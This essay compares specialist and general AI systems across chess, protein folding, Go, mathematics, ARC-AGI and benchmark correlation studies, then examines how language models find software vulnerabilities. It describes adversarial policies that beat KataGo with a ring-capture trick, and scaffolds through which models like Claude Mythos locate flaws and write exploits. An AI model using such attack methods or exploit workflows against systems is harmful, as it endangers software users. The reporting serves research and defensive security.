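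AlphaFold 2 has limits even within its own subject. It usually predicts one static shape, although many proteins move between several, and it gives little insight into how the chain folds. It is less accurate when a protein has few known relatives, and it is unreliable at predicting how a single mutation changes the structure. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also handles DNA and small molecules such as drugs. But biologists still have to decide which proteins are worth studying and plan experiments with them, because neither version has the general capability to do so.

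### When a specialist system is enough

The three systems have a good deal in common:

| System | Input and output | Source of the correct score | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess) | board position → move | the rules of chess | 44 million games against itself |
| Chess transformer | position and move → chance of winning | Stockfish | 15.3 billion estimates |
| AlphaFold 2 | amino acid sequence → positions in space | laboratory measurements | over 100,000 structures, plus many more sequences |

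In each case the input and output have a fixed format. A chess position, for example, fits into 77 characters. A computer can score any answer correctly with very little computation, though for proteins this is only because biologists had already measured the structures. There are also plenty of examples, from records or simulation. The number needed varies enormously. The chess transformer had about a hundred thousand times as many estimates as AlphaFold had measured structures, and AlphaFold's built-in geometry and the sequence databases made up for much of the difference.

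A program probably needs very little general capability to perform expertly at a task that meets these conditions, even if people need years of study to master it. Running a charity meets none of them, because nobody could list in advance everything its director might need to know, score a decision within a second, or run the charity a million times.

People can sometimes make a task meet the conditions by doing the general part themselves. For example, a biologist might turn a vague question about a disease into a sequence for AlphaFold. Answering the original question still requires general capability, which the biologist supplies.

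In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that specialists will generally beat generalists. They rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every problem, so a method does well only if it fits the problem at hand. A system with limited resources should therefore do better if it devotes them all to one task. Their main example is AlphaFold, and they doubt that an AI that also folds laundry could predict protein structures as well as a specialist.

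I find the theorem weaker support than it seems, because it covers every conceivable problem, including ones with no pattern, while real tasks have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure.

Their claim is also about which system is best. A general system can be worse than the specialised one and still perform at an expert or dangerous level.

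### A superhuman program that loses to a bad player

A specialist system can be strong on average and still fail badly in some cases. KataGo, a Go program that learned much as AlphaZero did, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program purely to beat it. This adversary could query KataGo's network on any position, and was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won over 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

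Yet the adversary is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it. It wins with a trick in which KataGo's stones form a large ring that KataGo fails to protect from capture. The adversary still won 72% of games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Human experts learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the trick also works against several other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

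KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the new versions defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this repair and two others by training new adversaries:

- **More ring positions in training.** A new adversary won 65% of games against the version from December 2023. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that this fell to 27% when KataGo searched sixteen times as many positions. A different adversary got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, and won 91% of games at a lower search setting.
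- **An arms race.** Over nine rounds, the team trained KataGo against an adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final version usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new one won 81% of games against it after using less than 5% as much computation.
- **Another type of network.** The team trained a Go program based on a transformer, and it fell for the ring as well.

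Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions in which it is weak. The rules scored all of KataGo's training games correctly, but the games were too similar. An easily computed, correct score is therefore not enough for reliable performance if an opponent can choose situations that the training left out.

General capability might help here. An amateur who hears about the trick once can recognise a ring of any size, while KataGo had trouble with slight variations even after a lot of training. But Tseng and colleagues point out that language models also fail badly on inputs designed to fool them, so the generality of current systems has not solved the problem. Such failures are serious in a program that defends a computer network against intelligent opponents, but much less serious in one used by an attacker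 who can try again elsewhere.

### Two routes to the mathematics olympiad

General models never caught up with specialised programs in chess, but in mathematics they did so in about a year. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school pupils, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together scored 28 of the 42 points on that year's problems, equal to a silver medal and one point short of gold.

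AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's approach to writing proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A step in the proof corresponds to a move, and a proof that Lean accepts corresponds to a win. AlphaGeometry combines a language model, which suggests extra points and lines to draw, with a program that works out what follows from them. Its developers trained it on computer-generated geometry problems. So both systems had a fixed format, a reliable score and as many examples as their developers could produce.

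Olympiad problems are not written in formal language, so people translated them by hand. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days to solve others, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

In July 2025, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental model from OpenAI each scored 35 points at the olympiad, enough for gold. Both were general language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit. The olympiad's graders marked Gemini's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its model's.

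The specialist systems came a year earlier, but general models were the first to reach gold. Their computing power is hard to compare, because a time limit doesn't show how many computers were running. The two approaches also overlapped. AlphaProof depended on a general model, because DeepMind used a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean for it to practise on. DeepMind also gave the 2025 Gemini extra training in mathematical reasoning.

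General models have since gone well beyond school mathematics. The hardest problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, called Tier 4, are at research level. When Epoch launched that tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the benchmark in between and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, but these changes can hardly explain most of the rise.

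Mathematics may have gone differently from chess because much of it is written in words and draws on many fields. A general model can read the question as written, which is part of the task. It also helps that computers can easily check answers to FrontierMath problems, so the result is weaker evidence about the parts of mathematics that lack such a check, like deciding which problems are worth solving.

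### Seven million parameters

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmark to test reasoning that a system can't acquire through practice alone. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. This is the benchmark that a specialist system should be least able to solve.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, nevertheless got a respectable score with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a network with only 7 million parameters. It starts with a rough answer and revises it up to 16 times, keeping a kind of scratchpad between revisions. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the work won first place among that year's paper awards. Jolicoeur-Martineau compared two versions of TRM with general models of the time, on ARC-AGI and on two other kinds of puzzle:

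| System | Parameters | Hard Sudokus | Large mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 5 or 19 million | 87.4% | 0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 0% | 0% | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini-high | not public | 0% | 0% | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4 (thinking) | 1.7 trillion | not given | not given | 66.7% | 16.0% |

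Removing attention, a mechanism that lets a network relate distant parts of its input to each other, made TRM better at Sudoku but useless at mazes, which gives an idea of how narrow these systems are. For Sudoku, TRM had only 1,000 training puzzles, each shuffled into 1,000 variants. A four-layer network did worse than a two-layer one, probably because it had too little data for its size.

TRM beat several well-known general models on ARC-AGI, but Grok 4 was already well ahead of it. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found that a public version of TRM scored 40% when it solved 1,000 variants of each puzzle and took a majority vote, but 29.25% with a single attempt. The repeated revisions added little, since the network had reached 38.25% after the first step.

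TRM needs a code that identifies each puzzle. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the codes with blank or wrong ones, the score fell to zero. The network learns these codes in training, so, unlike a person, it apparently needs new specialised training on the example grids of each batch of puzzles before it can attempt them. This is consistent with *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), which describes models of this type as trained from scratch on the competition's own tasks.

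General models have since come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Jolicoeur-Martineau used the public set, so the puzzles were not exactly the same, but the gap in scores is too large for that to matter much.

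The general model is now cheaper for the user as well. Training TRM for ARC-AGI took about three days on four high-end chips, or 288 chip-hours, which would cost $864 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour. Gemini could attempt the 400 puzzles of the public set for $208, at $0.52 each, with about twice TRM's accuracy. Google paid far more than $864 to train Gemini, but it spreads that cost over millions of users and all the tasks they use it for, while the cost of a specialist system has to be recovered from one task.

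## Do language models have one general ability?

If language models that are good at most tasks also tend to be good at any particular one, a general capability score should predict specialised performance well. Researchers have tested language models on enough tasks to check how closely their abilities correlate. They can't check this with the chess programs or AlphaFold, which have almost no general capability to measure.

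### One scale for models and benchmarks

Models outgrow most benchmarks within a few years, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no test in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper with funding from Google DeepMind, deals with this by placing all models and benchmarks on a single scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

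score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above that scores 73% and a model one unit below scores 27%. If the slope is 3, those models score 95% and 5%, so scores go from near zero to near perfect over a short stretch of the scale.

Suppose model A scores 88% on an easy benchmark with D = 0, and model B scores 27% on a hard one with D = 4. Both slopes are 1. Model A is two units above its benchmark, at C = 2, while model B is one unit below its own, at C = 3, so model B is more capable despite its lower score. Comparing two models that share no benchmark only works if enough other models have scores on both benchmarks to show how much harder the second one is. In practice, Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit all the scores.

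The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI. Epoch warns that developers can train for particular benchmarks and that open-weight developers show signs of doing so more aggressively, which would make their models look more generally capable than they are.

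Epoch AI estimates that the highest ECI of any model has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These work through a problem at length before they answer. Models of the older type improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI earlier put the rate at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. The testing organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year means that the time horizon doubles about every four months.

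### How well one ability predicts another

Across 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. So a model's rank on one benchmark typically predicts its rank on a benchmark in another category almost as well as it predicts its rank on one in the same category. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, so the individual correlations are rough.

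With a correlation of 0.68, a model's score in one category predicts its score in another only roughly. The first score accounts for about 46% of the variation in the second (0.68 squared, treating it as an ordinary correlation, which makes little difference here). The prediction error is therefore √(1 − 0.46), or about 0.73 standard deviations. Somebody who knew nothing about the model would have an error of one standard deviation, so knowing the first score removes only about a quarter of the error.

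If the scores follow a bell curve, a model that is exactly average in mathematics has about a 9% chance of being more than one standard deviation above average in coding, compared with 16% for a model chosen at random. For a model two standard deviations above average in mathematics, the best guess for coding is 1.36 standard deviations above average, with a 95% range from slightly below average to 2.8 above.

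A general score predicts better than a single benchmark because the peculiarities of the individual tests partly cancel out. The median correlation between the ECI and a single benchmark was 0.90, which leaves an error of 0.44 standard deviations. This correlation is somewhat inflated because the ECI includes the benchmarks it is predicting. More importantly, the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96. At 0.46, the error is 0.89 standard deviations, which is barely better than guessing the average score. An evaluator concerned with one dangerous task therefore needs to know the correlation for that task and can't rely on the median.

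### The general factor

Principal component analysis shows how many separate dimensions the scores vary along. It treats each model as a point in a space with one axis for each benchmark. If models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on the others, the points form a long, thin cloud. The analysis finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Each direction, or component, is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores and accounts for some of the variation among models. If the first component accounts for much more variation than any other and all its weights are positive, it is a general factor, a single dimension along which models are better or worse on all the benchmarks.

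Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first component accounted for about half the variation in benchmark scores. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, ranging from 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

The second component was much smaller, and barely larger than random data would produce. It separated agentic work, such as operating a computer or doing office tasks over many steps, from vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The paper's title calls this component "Claudiness". As Epoch points out, Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, which fits the pattern.

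Many models had no score on many of the benchmarks, so Epoch estimated the missing scores from the five most similar models. This may have hidden some real irregularities, because a model that is unexpectedly good at a benchmark it wasn't tested on will be given a score typical of similar models.

The share of the first component also depends on the number of benchmarks. If every pair of k benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component accounts for

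(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of the variation. For r = 0.5, this is 75% with two benchmarks, 60% with five and 51% with forty. A general factor that accounts for 90% of the variation on a handful of tests is therefore less impressive than it sounds. Tests of human abilities typically give 40% to 60%, so Epoch's figure for language models is well within the human range.

### One ability or many?

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise this one ability, which improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and each takes separate work to improve. They rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve every ability.

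Models' scores would look about the same whether or not a dangerous skill can be trained separately, but the level of general capability needed for the dangerous task would be very different. If the skill can't be trained separately, a model that has it will also have high general capability. If someone can train a model for that skill alone, the required level may be very low.

The Go programs fit the contingent world, but early large language models fit the other one, because they were trained only to predict the next word of ordinary text and still beat specialised programs at one language task after another. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries may be better evidence, because they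 would have less reason to spend this money if one kind of training improved everything. However, the specialised training may also generalise well.

Psychologists had much the same argument over a century ago. In 1904, Charles Spearman proposed that people's mental abilities are correlated because of a general intelligence. But as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* recounts, Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that the correlations can arise without one. Suppose there are a thousand unrelated small abilities and each test draws on a random 70% of them. Any two tests then share many abilities, and their scores correlate at about 0.7, close to Epoch's median.

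In Thomson's model, unlike in either of Epoch's worlds, there is no single ability, yet training for one task improves others because tasks share small abilities. How easily someone could build a specialist would then depend on how many of these abilities the task uses. It would be easy to train separately for a task that uses fifty of them and nearly impossible for one that uses nine hundred.

Epoch suggests telling the explanations apart by finding a benchmark for something unusual that is not in the models' training data, and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. If they do, that would favour a deep common ability, because no developer would have trained models for that particular skill. But outsiders don't know what the training data contains. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks get attention when leading models do badly on them, which would bias the choice of benchmark.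 A more direct test would be to train copies of one model on different narrow tasks and measure what else improves.

### Old models and new ones

Almost any two abilities will correlate if the sample includes both old and new models. For example, a sample might contain equal numbers of models from two generations. Within each generation, coding skill is uncorrelated with chemistry skill, and both have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the second generation averages 40 points higher on both, the correlation between coding and chemistry across the whole sample is 0.8, even though coding scores don't help predict which models within either generation are best at chemistry.

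Epoch AI mentions this problem. Its data for METR's time horizon run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order. Its data for Fiction.liveBench cover only models released since December 2024, so that benchmark's rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute tried to measure the effect in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. He collected scores for 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the scores were missing. For the 19 models with complete results on five of the benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. When he removed the part of each score that a straight-line trend over time would predict, that share fell to 77% and the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71. Progress over time therefore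 explains some but far from all of the general factor.

Krakauer also looked at separate periods, using four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer reads this as the rise and fall of a general factor, with models becoming more specialised since reasoning models appeared. He acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish that. Range restriction could also produce the fall, because the newest models all do well on these older tests and differ little from one another. When he instead added models to the sample one by one, the first component's share stayed above 90%, slipping only from a peak of 95.5% to 93.3%.

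Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is the correlations that remain after he removes the general factor. Of the ten correlations among the five benchmarks, seven become negative, and the average is −0.24. These negative values are mostly a product of the calculation. Because the benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the general factor, removing it forces each model's remaining scores to add up to about zero, so a model that is above average on one test must be below average on the others taken together. With five benchmarks, the average correlation must then be close to −1/4 whatever the models are like. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics was still positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing short programs.

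Size has a similar effect to age, since larger models tend to be better at everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 19 reasoning and language tasks from a public leaderboard. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when he adjusted for each model's number of parameters. At 0.48, a model's rank on one task accounts for only 23% of the variation in its rank on another.

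In a standard analysis of the same data, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In the version Kearns prefers, two factors accounted for similar shares, 41% and 36%. He attributes the single large factor to model size, but his own results make this doubtful. The preferred version adds model size and also replaces a straight-line relationship with an S-shaped curve, and the large factor splits even when he changes only the curve. Whether language models appear to have one general ability or two can therefore depend on which curve a researcher assumes.

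### Fifty-six subjects

The largest of these studies, *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), compares models' knowledge of 56 subjects, from nutrition to abstract algebra, using the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 multiple-choice questions. Xie, Xu and colleagues estimated a separate set of ability scores for each subject and defined general ability as the set of scores closest, on average, to all 56. Because some subjects have fewer than a hundred questions, their method pulls each subject's scores towards the general ones. They chose how strong to make this pull by testing the method's predictions.

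In most subjects, the models ranked in almost the same order as they did in general. The rank correlation was 0.98 for both virology and computer security, which are relevant to dangerous tasks. It was lowest in quantitative subjects, at 0.85 for abstract algebra and only 0.44 for college mathematics. Xie and colleagues conclude that a single general ability may not be enough to describe the models.

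The figure for virology may be misleading because the method gave no weight to about a fifth of all questions, which turned out to be useless for measuring ability. These questions were concentrated in certain subjects, including virology. Models answered 17% of them correctly, compared with 65% of the others, and models with high general ability did slightly worse on them than other models. The questions may have wrong answer keys, but if some are sound, the method has discarded the ones on which virology differs most from general knowledge.

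The 4,272 models are also less varied than their number suggests. About 98% are versions that hobbyists and companies made by retraining or merging a small number of base models. Versions of the same base model share most of their knowledge, so their similar strengths and weaknesses are unsurprising. Half of the models with a known size are small, at around 7 billion parameters, and may be guessing at many hard mathematics questions. Guessing would lower the correlation for college mathematics even if the underlying ability were the same.

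### Objections to a single scale

The ECI is meant to measure the distances between models as well as rank them. According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. The size of a step on the ECI follows from the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumes, and other curves can fit the scores just as well. IQ has the same defect. Test designers rank people and then spread the ranks out to fit a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only by convention.

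Lewis thinks this could even explain the apparent acceleration in 2024. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, and their slopes average about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks. If the tests had shifted towards what the new models were good at, the ECI would have risen faster without any change in the pace of progress. He considers the evidence far from conclusive.

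A threshold is still meaningful despite this objection, because it only requires that models can be ranked. If the scale were stretched so that the distance from 140 to 150 doubled, the same models would still be above the threshold and the same ones below it. The objection does undermine the simple additive formula, P = G + S, which requires a point of general capability to mean the same everywhere on the scale. It is safer to say that a certain kind of fine-tuning makes a model as good at a task as general models released a year later, since that comparison doesn't use units of capability.

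Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. They argue that any way of listing and weighting those goals and environments is arbitrary, so for any formula that yields a single score, an equally plausible one yields a very different score. They expect AI to remain a "strange" intelligence, superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, with errors that few people would make. On this view, neither a high score on one type of task nor an absurd mistake shows whether a system has broad ability.

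For existing models and tests, the choice of formula usually matters less than this suggests. If all the scores rise and fall together, almost any weighting gives nearly the same order. Xie and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.96 between their measure of general ability and a plain average over the subjects. But individual models can move far in the ranking. When they treated all 56 subjects as measuring one ability, 271 of the models fell by more than 1,000 places. The objection is therefore a weak criticism of the general trend but a much stronger reason not to rely on a single model's score, especially if the model is unusual.

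### The specialists missing from the data

Nearly all the models in these studies are general ones, and correlations among them reflect how developers have divided their efforts between tasks. The correlations are evidence about P(G, s), the performance of models with the specialised investment they happened to receive, and only indirectly about the ceiling C(G). Similarly, a coach who had only seen the results of decathletes, who train for ten events, could work out how well their sprinting predicts their shot put, but not how far someone would throw after ten years of practising only shot put.

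AlphaFold and the chess programs have no ECI because the tests can't be run on them. Leaving them out makes general capability and specialised performance look more closely linked than they are.

The ECI data include few language models built for a single purpose, and most of those are for writing code. Epoch AI cautions that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field. On 2 November 2023, DeepSeek released DeepSeek Coder 33B, a coding model, and 01.AI released Yi-34B, a general model of almost the same size. Epoch AI gives Yi-34B an ECI of 117 and DeepSeek Coder 33B an ECI of 96, about the same as a general model with 7 billion parameters from earlier that year. Anyone who used the ECI to decide which of the two to examine would have chosen Yi-34B, however good DeepSeek Coder 33B was at code.

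## Software vulnerabilities: can small models do what Claude Mythos did?

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could misuse, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of one. Some flaws survive for decades because few people have the skill and patience to find them. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general language model that it considered too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available.

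*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a related system, FreeBSD, and the model wrote an exploit for it that gave an outsider complete control of the machine. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked the model for exploits in the evening and had working ones the next morning.

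Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic didn't explicitly train the model for these skills, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". That would fit the "deep" explanation of the general factor, though writing code and finding flaws in it are hardly unrelated tasks. The claim is also only about how one model acquired the skills. A much less capable model might still reach the same level with enough specialised investment, as programs did in chess.

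### Detecting a flaw in the right piece of code

Within two days, AISLE, a start-up whose own system finds and repairs software flaws, published a rebuttal, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. In it, Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, reported giving the code behind two of Anthropic's main examples to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. He concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model. That conclusion suits AISLE, which builds such a system and can use anyone's models. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the question, because it sells models.

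Fort divides the work into stages: searching a large program for places worth examining, detecting a flaw in one of them, verifying that the flaw is real and, for an attack, building a working exploit. AISLE's experiment mainly tested detection.

For the FreeBSD test, Fort extracted the one function (a named section of a program) that contained the flaw and gave it to eight models. He told them what the function was for and which of its inputs came from the network, then asked about its security. All eight found the flaw. The smallest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

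The OpenBSD flaw is subtler because it consists of several small errors that do harm only in combination. One involves how computers handle very large numbers, which the models were told in the prompt to consider. GPT-OSS-120b recovered the whole chain of reasoning, and Kimi K2 recovered part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw's severity perfectly, declared the OpenBSD code safe.

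The hint probably mattered a great deal. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, another security company, gave five models the same OpenBSD function eight times each, with a plain request to find the vulnerability. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were among the leading models of the time. Only 4 of the 40 runs identified all three parts of the flaw, and in one of those the model still concluded that the code was safe. The other 36 all missed the part about large numbers.

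So detecting a simple flaw in an isolated function requires no more general capability than GPT-OSS-20b has. For a subtle flaw, a small model may be enough if somebody already suspects what is wrong, which is a large assumption. These small models can still read English and several programming languages and discuss most subjects, which makes them much more general than AlphaZero, so AISLE's results don't show that detection requires no general capability.

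Fort also found that the models' ranking changed from task to task. In one exercise, which uses a short piece of harmless code that looks dangerous, GPT-OSS-20b gave the right answer, while GPT-OSS-120b and many larger models did not. Fort describes the results from over 25 models as close to inverse scaling, where bigger models do worse. A single exercise is weak evidence for this, especially one that is probably in the models' training data, and Opus 4.6 gets it right.

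### Telling safe code from flawed code

After Fort published his results, a reader named Chase Brower tried GPT-OSS-20b on the FreeBSD function as its developers had repaired it. The model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran the flawed and the repaired version through his models. Six of them completed three runs on each:

| Model | Parameters in use at a time | Alarms on flawed code | False alarms on repaired code | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
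|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 5.1 billion | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | not given | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | D |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3.6 billion | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | C |
| Kimi K2 | not given | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | B− |

The models flagged a vulnerability in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Fort suspects that the prompt encouraged them to report something.

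Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of which have a real flaw, and a model behaves on all of them as this group did. It would find all five flaws, but it would also flag two-thirds of the other 9,995 functions, or about 6,660 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,330 would be real. At 15 minutes per alarm, checking them all would take one person most of a working year.

The false-alarm rate across a whole program is surely lower, because a repaired function that looks almost exactly like the flawed one is much harder to recognise as safe than ordinary harmless code. Eighteen runs on one function are also a tiny sample. But even a 1% false-alarm rate would give 100 false alarms for five real flaws. GPT-OSS-120b made no errors, which is encouraging but not conclusive, because a model that was wrong half the time would get three runs in a row right one time in eight.

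Taking a majority vote over several runs of the same model would help little here, since three of the six models made the mistake every time. A better remedy is a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors in how programs use memory, because a standard tool can detect any such error while a program runs. The model has to supply an input that makes the tool report an error. Anthropic had earlier reported 112 flaws found by Opus 4.6 to Firefox's developers, and all of them were real.

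The tool plays the same role in this task as the rules do in chess, and it needs no general capability. But the model still has to write an input that triggers the flaw, which is harder than describing it. Fort's models had no tools and ran no code, so his experiment can't show how many of them could have written such an input.

Without an automatic check, human review soon becomes the bottleneck. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that by 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 open-source projects. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. The other 21,119, which nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed, may be less reliable because Anthropic sends the most severe candidates out for review.

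General capability seems to help with verification. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage over earlier models in finding flaws is probably mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. This is partly because a model that can write exploits can test whether a suspected flaw is real.

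### Searching a whole program

AISLE's experiment left out the search, and a large program can have hundreds of thousands of files. Anthropic's scaffold for searching them is fairly simple. The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then examine different files, starting with the most promising, and run the program to test their guesses. A final copy reviews the reports. About a thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw.

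Semgrep made its test slightly more like a real search by giving its five models the whole file that contained each flaw. In 80 runs, 40 for each flaw, the models named the right function as their main finding only three times and as a lesser finding in another 18 runs. Semgrep concluded that none of these models could find the two flaws without extremely revealing hints. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the leading models recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw when they saw only the function.

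A third security company, Vidoc Security, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with two of the same models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a workflow in which the model divides a file into chunks and separate copies of it examine one chunk each. The FreeBSD file had 42 chunks. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts, as well as one in Botan, a cryptography library. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw all three times, while GPT-5.4 never did. Both models had only partial success with two other flaws from Anthropic's announcement.

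Opus 4.6 had missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. Since the model was the same, the workflow probably explains most of the improvement, although the companies' prompts and scoring also differed. The improvement is large for such a simple workflow, and the model planned the chunks itself. But Vidoc chose the file knowing that it contained a flaw, and it doesn't report how many false alarms there were. It also sells a product for finding and fixing flaws.

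Niels Provos, the security researcher who added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998, has run more complete searches. In an article published by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, he describes a scaffold that keeps a journal of each investigation. One copy of the model reads the journal and decides which specialised copy to run next. With Opus 4.6, the scaffold found a new flaw in a widely used media framework, though Provos had to help with the final test. In the same scaffold, GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, then found an 18-year-old flaw in another important library and confirmed it by running code.

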